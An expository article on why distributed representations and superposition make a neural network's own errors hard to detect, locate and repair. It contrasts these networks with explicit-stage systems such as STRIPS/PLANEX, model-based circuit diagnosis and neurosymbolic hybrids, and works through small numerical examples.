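# Why distributed representations make a neural network's own errors hard to find and repair

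## What checking and repairing one's own work requires

To correct its own mistakes, a system has to detect that something has gone wrong, find the step responsible and change that step without spoiling the rest of the work. Conventional software can often do this because programmers build it from separate stages with named intermediate results. It is harder for neural networks, the trained programs behind today's language models and much of machine vision and robot control. A network spreads each intermediate result over many small computing elements, and each element takes part in many results. Researchers call this a distributed representation. Networks use it because it has advantages, but it makes their errors hard to trace and fix.

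### Detecting, locating and repairing

Suppose a robot in a parcel depot scans each parcel's label, looks up the postcode, picks a van, drives to the van's bay and loads the parcel. One day it puts a parcel for Leeds on the van for Bristol.

The first task is to detect that something is wrong. Suppose a robot loads parcels into vans, and the driver of the Bristol van counts 41 parcels when the list has 40. The driver can't tell the cause from the count, so the second task is to locate the step that failed. The scanner may have misread a digit, the route table may have been out of date, or the robot may have picked the right van but driven to the wrong bay. The third task is to repair the error. If the scanner was at fault, the robot must correct the digit, work out the right van again and move that one parcel, leaving the other 40 where they are.

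Spacecraft engineers divide the work in the same way. NASA's *HR-37* calls for detecting, isolating and recovering from faults in space systems. In NASA's *Fault-Detection, Fault-Isolation, and Recovery (FDIR) Techniques*, isolating a fault means tracing it to the component that failed. Engineers can succeed at one step and still fail at the next. According to the notes to *HR-37*, they cannot detect or isolate every catastrophic fault in time, and they cannot recover from some faults even after isolating them.

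*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the standard terms. A failure is a departure from correct service that the user can see, such as the parcel going on the wrong van. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as the wrong digit in the robot's memory. A fault is the cause of the error, such as a dirty scanner lens. Many errors never become failures. If the misread postcode is on the same van's round, the parcel still goes on the right van and nobody learns that the lens is dirty. A check on results alone would miss that error, and would catch the others only after they had caused failures.

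An ordinary program often makes an error easy to detect by stopping with a message at the line that went wrong. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent (a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools) can fail silently. This is a bigger problem in long tasks. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a run may contain hundreds of steps and fail because of a single early decision.

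### Four requirements

Detecting, locating and repairing draw on four things:

1. An intermediate state that an inspector can read. Somewhere between the label and the van, the robot must hold something like "postcode BS1, van 2".
2. A statement of what that state should be. "BS1" is a perfectly good postcode, and it is wrong only because the customer's order has "LS1".
3. A record of which step depends on which. The choice of van depends on the postcode, and the postcode does not depend on the van, so an inspector who finds both wrong should start with the postcode.
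4. A way to rewrite one step alone, so that the steps depending on it change and the others do not.

Some direct evidence suggests that a statement of what should happen and a record of dependence help locate errors. *FALAT* (2026) describes a method for finding the decisive error in an agent's run, defined as one whose correction would make the run succeed. The method uses both the task's expected behaviour and the dependencies between steps. On the harder, hand-crafted part of a benchmark of failed runs, it identified the right step 29.1% of the time, compared with 17.0% for a rival method using the same language model. In *DeFA* (2026), removing information about how errors pass from step to step lowered accuracy in identifying the exact step, even when the set of candidates stayed the same.

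Both results come from recorded runs, whose steps an inspector can read, yet the better method still missed about seven in ten decisive steps on the hard cases. A readable state is therefore far from enough for finding errors.

Being able to rewrite a step helps to locate a fault as well as repair it. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes an existing technique, DoVer, that tests a suspected fault by changing an intermediate state and checking whether the failure disappears. The robot's engineer could do the same by entering the correct postcode and letting the robot carry on. If the parcel now goes to the right van, the fault was in the scan.

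The work must be checked again after any repair. Avižienis and colleagues recommend repeating the original verification, because a correction can have unwanted consequences elsewhere. The following sections examine whether neural networks meet these four requirements.

### How a neural network computes

A network consists of units, or neurons, that each hold one number at a time. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) gives the basic rule that a unit influences its neighbour by its own number times the weight, or strength, of the connection between them. Each unit combines the influences reaching it and applies a simple formula to get its own number. Engineers usually arrange units in layers, so that each layer computes its numbers from those of the layer before. The numbers at one layer for one input form a list, or vector, called the layer's activation.

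Training sets a network's weights, and in ordinary use they then stay the same for every input, so repairing a weight affects every later run that uses it. The network computes new activations on each run, so changing one affects only that run. A bad weight therefore resembles a fault, such as the dirty lens, and a bad activation resembles an error, such as the misread digit.

Smolensky also notes that the units between input and output never receive target values, even during training. The training procedure compares the network's final output with the right answer and adjusts the weights, and the middle units take whatever values help produce the right output. So nobody has written down what a middle activation ought to be, and it can't be checked the way the robot's postcode can be checked against the customer's order.

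Current language models are transformers, networks that process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their computation in a form that most later work has adopted. The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through alternating layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and the other layers process each token separately. The model then converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

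Older networks replace the representation at each layer. A transformer adds to it, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, and the rule for one layer is short:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + F_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

Here h_(ℓ−1) is the vector before layer ℓ, and F_ℓ is what that layer computes from it. The vector h is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its result back, so the final vector is the original token vector plus the results of all the layers. Information that one layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. In large models the stream has up to tens of thousands of dimensions, and GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers.

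*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains why the components of a standard transformer can pass information across layers and positions only through the residual stream. An inspector therefore knows where to look for anything an early layer passes to a late one, but not yet how to interpret it.

### Local and distributed representation

The difficulty of reading comes from the coding. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrast two ways for a network to represent a set of things. A local representation gives each thing a unit of its own. A distributed representation gives each thing a pattern over many units, and every unit takes part in many patterns. With four on/off units, A to D, and three animals, the two codings might look like this:

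| Animal | Local code (A B C D) | Distributed code (A B C D) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 |
| Gorilla | 0 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 1 |
| Salmon | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 1 |

In the local code, unit B is active only for gorillas, but in the distributed code, unit C is active for both chimpanzees and salmon, so an inspector who sees only C learns little.

One reason to accept this is that distributed codes have greater capacity. Four units can represent four animals in the local code, but they have sixteen on/off patterns. Hinton and colleagues make a similar argument for positions in space. In their example, each unit responds to any point within a circular zone, and the zones overlap. As a point moves along a straight line, its code changes whenever it crosses the edge of a zone. With larger zones, the point crosses more edges, so the code distinguishes more positions. In a space of k dimensions,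 with n units and zones of radius r, accuracy grows in proportion to n × r^(k−1). Doubling the radius in six dimensions therefore multiplies accuracy by 32. If every unit has a small zone to itself, accuracy grows only with the kth root of n. The gain depends on few things being present at once, because otherwise their patterns blur together. Modern networks appear to use the same sparseness to store more properties than they have dimensions, which is called superposition.

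The second attraction is generalisation. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will think it more likely that gorillas do too. A distributed code produces this effect automatically. With the code in the table above, we can teach the network the fact about chimpanzees by giving units A, B and C a weight of ⅓ each towards a "likes onions" output. Chimpanzees then score 1. Gorillas, which share A and B, score ⅔ without any training on gorillas, and salmon score ⅓.

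The same arithmetic shows how a repair can change other answers. Suppose gorillas turn out to dislike onions, and an engineer brings their score down to 0 by setting the weight from unit D to −⅔. The chimpanzee score correctly stays at 1. But unit D is also active for salmon, so their score drops from ⅓ to −⅓, although there is no new information about salmon. In the local code, the engineer could have changed the one weight from unit B without affecting any other animal. Larger networks can keep such side effects small, and Hinton and colleagues describe how many slight changes to the weights can largely cancel out for unrelated patterns. For similar patterns the changes add up, which generalisation requires.

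Distributed codes also tolerate damage. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to link 20 three-letter words to arbitrary meanings through 20 intermediate units, each of which served many words. The trained network gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. After they removed one intermediate unit, it failed only 140 of 10,000 tests. The failures were spread over several words, and none was lost completely. Yet 83 of the 140 wrong answers were exactly the meaning of some other word, so a check for malformed output would have missed them.

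Networks with local codes can behave in a similar way, so neither the benefit nor the problem is due to distributed coding alone. In *Connectionism and the Mind*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2002) ran a network with one unit for each of 27 fictional gang members and gave it a description of a man called George with his age wrong. The description fitted nobody, but the network settled on the nearest matches. George and another man with identical properties had activations of 0.31, and a third man had 0.30. The answer was useful, but the network gave no sign that the description contained a mistake. An engineer could at least read off which men it had settled on, because each had his own unit.

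A distributed representation need not span the whole network. Hinton and colleagues expected networks to use separate modules for very different kinds of content, with patterns spread out inside each module. An engineer may therefore be able to narrow an error down to a region even when no single unit is responsible.

### Tools, and who uses them

Four terms recur in research on networks' internal states. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from a network's activations, for example whether the robot's network has registered "Leeds". AUROC, a common score for such detectors, is the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another, to test what that activation causes. Steering adds a chosen vector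 to an activation during a run to change the network's behavior.

Probes make a network's state partly readable, patching helps show which parts of the computation depend on which others, and steering offers a partial way to rewrite a step. None of them provides a standard for what the state should be. With a probe, that standard must come from whoever chooses the labels and decides which one is right for the case at hand.

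Who inspects the network also matters. An outside engineer can spend days on one error, compare many runs and discard most hypotheses. Elhage and colleagues liken this work to a programmer reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program.

An automatic monitor has to produce its result while the system runs. Probes began as a way to find out what information a trained model's activations contain. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes their more recent use as live safety monitors, which often work earlier and with less computation than classifiers that read the text. *Undercurrent* (2026) is software for attaching probes to language models in service. Some of its probes run in the path of the computation and can halt the model's output, while others only observe. Users must supply their own trained probes, so they still have to decide what to check for.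 Halting also falls short of repair, because it blocks a wrong output without producing the right one.

The most demanding arrangement is a system that inspects itself. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) argues that language models can monitor and control some of their own activations. Older engineering experience suggests caution about relying on this ability. Avižienis and colleagues stress that the mechanisms for handling faults need protection from faults themselves, and that running two copies of the same design does not remedy a persistent design flaw, because both copies contain it. A language model that rereads its own answer uses the same weights that produced it, so a flaw in those weights can spoil both the answer and the check.

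## How a system with explicit stages finds and fixes a fault

By the early 1970s, engineers had written software that could notice a failed step in a robot's plan and resume from the right place. The software stored the results of each stage in a form that a person or another program could read, such as a line of a plan or a list of conditions. Later researchers used the same kind of explicit description to work out which part of a machine had broken. The limits of this approach are one reason for combining readable symbols with neural networks.

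### Resuming a plan after a failed step

The Stanford Research Institute's robot was a wheeled vehicle, linked by radio to a computer, that moved between rooms and pushed boxes. A program called STRIPS made its plans, and another, PLANEX, carried them out.

STRIPS describes each action with three lists. The preconditions must be true before the action starts, the add list contains the statements the action makes true, and the delete list contains those it makes false. For the parcel robot, picking up a parcel from a shelf has the preconditions "robot at shelf", "parcel on shelf" and "gripper empty". It adds "robot holding parcel" and deletes "parcel on shelf" and "gripper empty". The planner can use these lists to compute what should be true before and after each step.

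Take a plan with four steps, for a robot that starts at the door with its gripper empty:

1. Drive from the door to the shelf.
2. Pick up the parcel.
3. Drive from the shelf to the van.
4. Put the parcel in the van.

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, store a plan like this in a triangle table. Each row lists the conditions that one step needs, and each column shows where those conditions come from. The full table also records side effects, which this version leaves out:

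| Needed for | True at the start | Added by step 1 | Added by step 2 | Added by step 3 | Added by step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | robot at door | | | | |
| Step 2 | parcel on shelf, gripper empty | robot at shelf | | | |
| Step 3 | | robot at shelf | | | |
| Step 4 | | | robot holding parcel | robot at van | |
| Goal | | | | | parcel in van |

The upper right of the table is empty because no step can depend on a later one. The table therefore shows how steps depend on earlier ones, as well as what should be true.

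Before running step 3, PLANEX checks a rectangular block of the table called a kernel. This kernel includes the row for step 3 and all the rows below it, but only the columns to the left of "Added by step 3". It contains "robot at shelf" and "robot holding parcel", the conditions that the remaining steps need but don't produce. Checking only the row for step 3 would not be enough, because the robot could drive to the van with an empty gripper and step 4 would then fail.

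Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, computes the same sets by working backwards from the goal. A recent blog post that shares the 1972 paper's title, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, puts the rule in modern notation. With K for the set of conditions before a step, it amounts to:

K_i = (K_(i+1) − add_i) ∪ pre_i

In words, take the conditions that must hold after step i, remove those that the step adds, and include its preconditions. The rule applies only if the step deletes nothing that the later steps need. For the parcel plan it gives:

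| Resume at | Conditions that must all hold |
|---|---|
| Finished | parcel in van |
| Step 4 | robot holding parcel, robot at van |
| Step 3 | robot holding parcel, robot at shelf |
| Step 2 | robot at shelf, parcel on shelf, gripper empty |
| Step 1 | robot at door, parcel on shelf, gripper empty |

After every action, PLANEX goes down this list from the top and stops at the first row whose conditions all hold. Suppose the gripper misses the parcel in step 2. The parcel is not in the van, so the task is unfinished. The robot is not holding it, which rules out steps 4 and 3. But the robot is at the shelf, the parcel is still there and the gripper is empty, so PLANEX runs step 2 again.

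The same check also lets the robot skip steps. If a worker has already put the parcel in the van, the first row holds and the robot stops. If the parcel falls on the floor beside the van, no row holds and the robot needs a new plan. In Fikes's version, STRIPS then looks for a way to make any one of the rows hold. Picking the parcel up off the floor would make the row for step 4 hold, and the robot could finish the original plan from there.

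Fikes describes a harder case in which the robot must push three boxes together using a model of the rooms that contains three errors. The model has box 1 in the wrong place, omits box 5 and shows a closed door as open. On its way to box 1, the robot bumps into box 5, photographs it and adds it to the model. PLANEX selects the same step again, and this time the robot drives around box 5. It finds no box where box 1 should be, takes another picture and corrects the model. Box 1 is already next to box 2, so PLANEX skips the step of pushing it there. At the closed door, no set of conditions holds, so STRIPS makes a new plan that uses two other doors.

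The 1972 version is somewhat more flexible because it stores plans with variables in place of particular objects. In one example from Fikes and colleagues, the robot has to push a box under a window but finds another box already there. PLANEX can then use that box and continue.

This method finds the step to resume from, but not the cause of the failure. If the gripper's motor has burnt out, the conditions for step 2 still hold after every attempt, so the rule keeps selecting step 2. Finding the cause requires a model of the robot's parts as well as its plan.

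### Working out which part is broken

Researchers developed a general method for this in the 1980s, mainly on electronic circuits. It compares what a correct model predicts with what an engineer observes. de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, illustrate it with a circuit of three multipliers (M1, M2 and M3) and two adders (A1 and A2). With the inputs they chose, the circuit should compute:

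- M1: 3 × 2 = 6
- M2: 2 × 3 = 6
- M3: 2 × 3 = 6
- A1 adds the results of M1 and M2, so output F should be 12.
- A2 adds the results of M2 and M3, so output G should be 12.

The engineer measures F = 10 and G = 12. The value of F is a symptom, because the predicted value was 12. That prediction assumed that M1, M2 and A1 were all working, so at least one of them must be faulty. A set of components that cannot all be working is called a conflict set, and {M1, M2, A1} is the first one here.

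The correct value of G gives a second conflict set. If M3 and A2 work, then M2 must have produced 6, because 6 + 6 = 12. If M1 and A1 also work, F should have been 12. So M1, M3, A1 and A2 cannot all be working either.

A diagnosis has to explain both conflicts, so it must include at least one component from each. There are four smallest ways to do this:

- A1 alone
- M1 alone
- M2 and A2 together
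- M2 and M3 together

M2 can't be the only faulty part. If it produced 4, F would be 10 as observed, but G would be 10 as well. A second fault would have to bring G back up to 12.

Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, gives the general definition. Let SD be the description of the system, OBS the observations and Δ a set of components. Then Δ is a diagnosis if it is a minimal set for which

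SD ∪ OBS ∪ {c works normally, for every component c outside Δ}

is logically consistent. "Minimal" means that no smaller part of Δ would do. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets, where a hitting set contains at least one member of each. This link remains a basis for work on diagnosis, and *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) starts from it too.

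The definition requires a model of how each part works, but not a list of the ways it can break. It can also allow more than one explanation for a fault. Every value in the circuit has a name and a known correct value, but knowing whether each of the two outputs is right still leaves four explanations, so the engineer has to check values inside the circuit.

The most useful measurement is M1's output. A reading of 4 would mean that M1 is faulty, while 6 would clear M1 for these inputs and leave A1 as the only single-component explanation. De Kleer and Williams choose the measurement that will, on average, leave the least uncertainty about the diagnosis, which they calculate using the probability that each component fails. If every component fails independently 1% of the time, a given single fault is about a hundred times as likely as a given pair of faults.

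Their method also applies beyond hardware. They count processes and even steps in a logical inference as components, provided that someone can state what each should do. The parcel robot's scanner, route table and wheels would qualify, but a middle layer of a neural network generally would not, because no one has stated what its activations should do.

### Programs that diagnose their own plans

HACKER, which Gerald Sussman described in 1975, was an early program that repaired its own plans when they failed. The plans were short programs for stacking toy blocks. Suppose HACKER has to put block A on block B, and block B on block C. If it starts by putting A on B, it can't move B without taking A off again. HACKER recognised this as a known kind of bug, in which preparing for one goal undoes another, and reversed the order. It could do this because its plans included a record of what each step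 was for.

*A Model-based Approach to Learning from Attention-focusing Failures* (Freed and Collins, 1993) cites Sussman's work as an example of learning from failed expectations. It goes further, proposing that an agent diagnose its own decision-making the way an engineer diagnoses a circuit. When a plan fails unexpectedly, the agent consults a model of itself, finds the component responsible and changes it so the failure does not recur.

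Their example is a passenger on the Tokyo subway who gets absorbed in a novel and misses a stop, even though the train announces every station. At least three explanations fit:

- The passenger never heard the announcement.
- The passenger heard it but did not register that it mattered.
- The passenger was unsure, decided to check the station sign and then forgot.

The same outcome can come from faults in different components, which need different repairs. Freed and Collins model the listener as a network of detectors, some for individual sounds and others for whole names. Each detector has rules for drawing conclusions, using expectations to narrow the search, and deciding which tests to run first. They list the ways a detector can fail, such as lacking the knowledge to recognise a name or running the right test too late. Each kind of failure points to one or more general repairs. For example,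 if a detector lacks a useful expectation, the agent can create a new rule to supply it.

They also point out that a decision-maker's diagnosis must be detailed enough to choose between the available repairs, whereas for a circuit it is usually enough to know which part to replace. Knowing that "attention failed" would not tell the passenger whether to listen harder or to write down the intention to check the sign.

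All of this depends on the self-model covering a wide range of possible errors. Freed and Collins acknowledge that earlier self-models had relied mostly on assumptions specific to one kind of task.

### Where explicit models fall short

An explicit model can reveal only the faults that its author allowed for. De Kleer and Williams's method assumes that components do not change their behaviour over time, which excludes a loose connection that fails now and then. It also assumes that measuring the device does not affect it. If the model treats all wires as sound, the method can explain a short circuit only by attributing it to a component.

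Plans have the same weakness. If the parcel is in the van but crushed, the condition "parcel in van" is still met, and PLANEX would report success. The models behind plans always leave out something about the real world, according to the blog post on the 1972 paper. PLANEX also checks its conditions against the robot's record of the world, so a mistake in that record can make a failed step look successful until a sensor reading corrects the record.

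A second difficulty is the number of possible explanations. If any combination of components may be faulty, a system with n components starts with 2^n candidates, which is 32 for the five-part circuit and more than a thousand trillion for 50 parts. Conflict sets rule out many candidates at once, and it often helps to list only the minimal diagnoses. But de Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter (1990), in *Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems*, point out that the number of diagnoses is typically very large and that the minimal ones do not always characterise the rest. Reiter notes that no procedure can compute the diagnoses for every system described in full first-order logic, but that they can be computed for many practical systems, including simple digital circuits. His published algorithm could miss some diagnoses, and Smith and Wilkerson co-wrote a correction.

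The third difficulty is getting good symbols. Someone has to decide that "parcel on shelf" is a useful condition and then connect it to the camera. In *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021) describe this work as a bottleneck, especially in new situations where nobody is available to do it. Their system, Latplan, learns its own symbols from pairs of images that show the world before and after an action. A conventional planner can then use these symbols to solve picture puzzles.

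However, a stage can be explicit enough for a program to check without being meaningful to a person. Latplan's symbols have names such as z16 and z194. An action might require z36 to be true and z16 to be false, and make z60 true. A program could check those conditions as PLANEX does, but a person reading them would not know what had gone wrong in the puzzle.

### Minsky's comparison of symbols and networks

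Marvin Minsky (1990) argued in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* that symbolic and connectionist systems were both too inflexible. Symbolic programs could reason about goals and causes, but they handled exceptions badly, and rules added to cover the exceptions tended to interact with the old ones in unexpected ways. Connectionist systems, now called neural networks, were good at recognising patterns but poor at reasoning. That last judgement is out of date for modern language models, but his remarks on opacity are still relevant to how a system could find its own errors.

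Minsky called opacity the most serious limitation of networks, writing that the knowledge in a network's numerical coefficients "is not accessible outside that net." He suspected that the problem is so hard that even brains have evolved little ability to solve it. But he also proposed that some parts of a brain learn to model what other parts do, mostly by observing their behaviour but partly through "direct channels into the interiors of those other networks."

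He also accepted that an outside system might in principle model a network accurately by testing hypotheses about its internal structure. But he doubted this would be useful, because a model that merely duplicated the network would be no easier to understand. He thought a simpler, approximate model in terms the observer already had would be better. So in the essay he conjectured that inspection is very difficult, but did not prove that it is impossible.

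Minsky thought the difficulty grows as representations become more distributed, because assigning credit for a success or forming a new hypothesis is harder when the old hypothesis was never stated. But he saw a version of the same problem in symbolic systems. Rewriting a logical formula in a standard form can produce terms that individually mean almost nothing and remove the structure that made the formula understandable. His remedy was to build systems that combine distributed and symbolic representations.

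### Readable symbols between neural parts

Several kinds of hybrid now follow that advice. In a concept bottleneck model, a network predicts concepts that people have chosen, and a second part uses those concepts to produce the answer. A parcel-sorting model might predict "fragile sticker", "torn label" and "heavy" from a photograph and then choose how to handle the parcel. A worker who sees that the model has missed the sticker can change "fragile sticker" from no to yes, and the second part will work out the handling again. This is repair in place, in which someone corrects a faulty intermediate result and the computation continues from it.

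In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) note that models with a readable stage depend on a suitable vocabulary of concepts and usually need training examples in which people have labelled each concept. Newer versions use pretrained models to supply the concepts, which saves labelling but may bring in those models' mistakes about them. Users can correct a concept only if they understand it well enough to tell when it is wrong.

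Neurosymbolic networks replace the second part with an explicit program or set of logical rules. A standard test is visual addition, in which a network reads two handwritten digits and a symbolic program adds them. The training data usually give only the sum, so images of a 3 and a 5 are labeled 8, with no labels for the individual digits.

Bembenek and Murray (2024), in *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, explain why this matters. They divide the system into a network f, a function g that turns the network's numbers into symbols, and a symbolic program p. For an input x, they distinguish two kinds of correctness:

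- Output correctness: p(g(f(x))) is the right answer.
- Symbol correctness: g(f(x)) is the right set of symbols for the input.

If the program is right, correct symbols guarantee a correct answer, but the system can also get the right answer from misread symbols. A system that reads the 3 and the 5 as two 4s still answers 8. Nine ordered pairs of digits add up to 8, so checking the answer alone doesn't show which pair the system read.

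The error shows up when the symbols are used for another task. If an engineer replaced addition with subtraction, a system that had read the images as 3 and 5 would correctly give −2 without further training, while one that had read them as 4 and 4 would give 0. The second system's explanation of its original answer, "4 + 4 = 8", was valid arithmetic but did not describe the images.

In some tasks, a system can give the correct answer every time even though it assigns the wrong symbol to every input. Bembenek and Murray give the example of a program that receives two handwritten bits and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. The swap doesn't change whether the two bits match, so every answer is still correct.

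More training data of the same kind would not help, because both readings fit every possible example equally well. Bembenek and Murray conclude from this that training on outputs alone cannot guarantee correct symbols in general. Their result assumes the network gets no other information about the symbols. Labelling some individual digits would settle which reading is correct, and pretraining on individual digits could too. Many tasks also constrain the symbols more tightly. In visual addition, a sum of 0 is possible only if both digits are 0, so the network can identify 0 and use it to learn the other digits.

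The same problem can affect safety. Marra and colleagues discuss a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Since both call for the same action, the system may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights. An ordinary car would still stop for both. If engineers reused the system's concepts in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians, the mistake could be fatal. An explicit safety layer that checks each action against the rules would not necessarily catch the mistake, because its guarantees depend on the perception system identifying objects correctly.

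Explanations from such systems therefore cover only part of the computation. According to Marra and colleagues, when a system keeps its symbolic part explicit, an inspector can trace how the predicted symbols led to the answer. That trace is faithful to the symbolic computation, but it does not explain how the network arrived at the symbols. A language model's written reasoning is also readable, and there is a similar question about how well it explains the computation behind it. To learn why a network read a 3 as a 4, an engineer has to study the network itself, for instance by tracing the circuits that produced the reading.

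## Why a network's intermediate state cannot be read off in the same way

PLANEX could check whether the robot was holding the parcel because "robot holding parcel" had its own entry in a table. A neural network's activation has no such entries. Each of its numbers usually depends on many features, which are properties of the input or the computation that the network represents. Much of the difficulty in reading an activation comes from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

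### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer in the parcel robot's network has only two units but must record three problems: a torn label, a wet box and a handwritten address. It can represent each problem as an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart:

- torn label: (1, 0)
- wet box: (−0.5, 0.87)
- handwritten address: (−0.5, −0.87)

If a parcel has several problems, the layer's activation is the sum of their arrows. An inspector can test for a problem by taking the dot product of the activation and that problem's arrow (multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results). The dot product of an arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5.

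| Problems present | Activation | Readout for torn label | Readout for wet box | Readout for handwritten address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Torn label | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Torn label and wet box | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the inspector counts any readout above 0.25 as a problem, they will read every parcel with one or two problems correctly. But a parcel with all three problems produces exactly the same activation as a parcel with none, so no method of reading the layer can tell them apart.

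Different combinations of feature strengths can also produce the same activation. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three arrows for red, green and blue. A dark red, with red at strength ⅓ and no green or blue, has the activation (⅓, 0). A salmon pink, with red at 1 and green and blue at ⅔ each, has the same activation, because adding equal amounts of all three colours does not change the activation. If an inspector knows that at most two colours can be present, only the dark red fits.

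Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. If each problem independently affects half of all parcels, one parcel in eight has all three, but if each affects one parcel in a hundred, only one in a million does. The network can then record a third problem with almost no effect on its ordinary work.

The network represents unusual combinations of features poorly, and an error may well be one of these combinations. Suppose the network also has features for the destinations Leeds and Bristol. A parcel goes to only one place, so the network can save space by giving the two features opposite directions, such as +1 and −1 along a single dimension. A smudged label that activates both equally then gives 0, the same as no destination at all, so this code cannot represent the conflict that the inspector would want to see.

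### Why single neurons have several meanings

Reading one neuron at a time does not work in this example either. The first neuron is 1 for a torn label alone and −0.5 for either of the other problems alone, so a value of 0.5 could mean a torn label with a wet box or a torn label with a handwritten address. The second neuron's value rises for a wet box and falls for a handwritten address. Both neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. A layer that represents more features than it has neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron.

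Larger components have the same problem. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review evidence that attention heads are polysemantic too and that some representations may span several layers. They conclude that a network's built-in parts are not the natural units for understanding it.

There is even less reason to expect single numbers in the residual stream to mean something. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that an engineer could scramble the coordinates of a model's word vectors with a linear transformation and reverse it in the weights that read them. Every coordinate would have a different value, but the model would behave exactly as before. By contrast, the layers between readings of the stream apply a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to each neuron separately.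 This makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons, but in large language models they rarely do.

### What theory and toy models show

The parcel example is a case of a general formula. If feature i has strength z_i and direction f_i, the activation x is

x = z_1 f_1 + z_2 f_2 + … + z_n f_n

When every direction has length 1, the readout for feature j is

f_j · x = z_j + Σ_(i≠j) z_i (f_i · f_j)

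The first term is the strength the inspector wants to measure, and the sum after it is interference from the other active features. For a torn label and a wet box, the torn-label readout is 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0.5. Interference is severe in two dimensions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a large network can represent many features that barely interfere with each other.

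In 2022, Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks adopt such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then restore it. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity:

- When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three.
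- When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposite pairs.
- When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Superposition was worthwhile only with a ReLU at the output, and networks without one never used it. In the parcel example, a ReLU would turn the readouts 1, −0.5, −0.5 into 1, 0, 0, so a single problem would be recovered exactly. The experiments also support the worry about Leeds and Bristol. The networks tended to give opposite directions to features that never occurred together and, where possible, perpendicular directions to features that always occurred together. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this would apply to real networks.

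In August 2026, Ivanitskiy and colleagues published a theory of how many features can be active before the readouts fail. They consider features that are either on or off and an inspector who applies a threshold to each readout. In one of their examples, 50 features share 25 dimensions, and any two directions overlap by 1/7, positively or negatively. The inspector correctly identifies a pattern of six active features, but their formula guarantees success for every pattern only up to three. With four active features, interference can raise an inactive feature's readout to 4/7. It can also lower an active feature's readout from 1 to 4/7, so no threshold separates the two cases.

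With d dimensions and n features, well-spaced directions provably allow correct readings of almost all random patterns with up to about d / log n active features. Correct readings of every pattern are guaranteed only up to about √d active features. For 4,096 dimensions and a million features, these limits are roughly 300 and 64, ignoring constant factors. An inspector's method can therefore pass a test on thousands of typical inputs and still misread a combination of features that the test did not include.

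Better methods of reading an intermediate state exist. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) stresses that a network can encode features linearly without an inspector being able to recover them linearly. For a million features with 100 active at once, the paper estimates that a linear readout needs about 20,000 dimensions, while a search for a sparse combination of features that matches the activation needs only about 920. A typical transformer has around 4,096 dimensions, so it could hold information that the search would recover and the linear readout would not. However, the search works only if the inspector already knows the feature directions.

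### Further obstacles to reading a state

Finding those directions is hard because many descriptions fit the same activation. A torn label and a wet box together give (0.5, 0.87), which is also an arrow of length 1. Suppose one inspector's dictionary, or list of feature directions, includes "storm damage" at (0.5, 0.87). That inspector would report one feature, while an inspector whose dictionary lists only "torn label" and "wet box" would report two. Both descriptions reproduce the activation exactly. If the robot should replace torn labels but leave wet boxes alone, the choice of description affects the repair.

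*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that this ambiguity has limits. It assumes that every activation is a sum of at most K features, that the feature directions are distinct enough, and that every combination of K features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. It proves that only one dictionary of the same size can then describe every activation with at most K features. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2K features for some inputs. For example, a dictionary with a word for "storm damage" but none for "wet" needs extra words to describe a box that is only wet. Real data will not contain every possible combination of features, so the theorem does not establish that a trained network has a unique dictionary.

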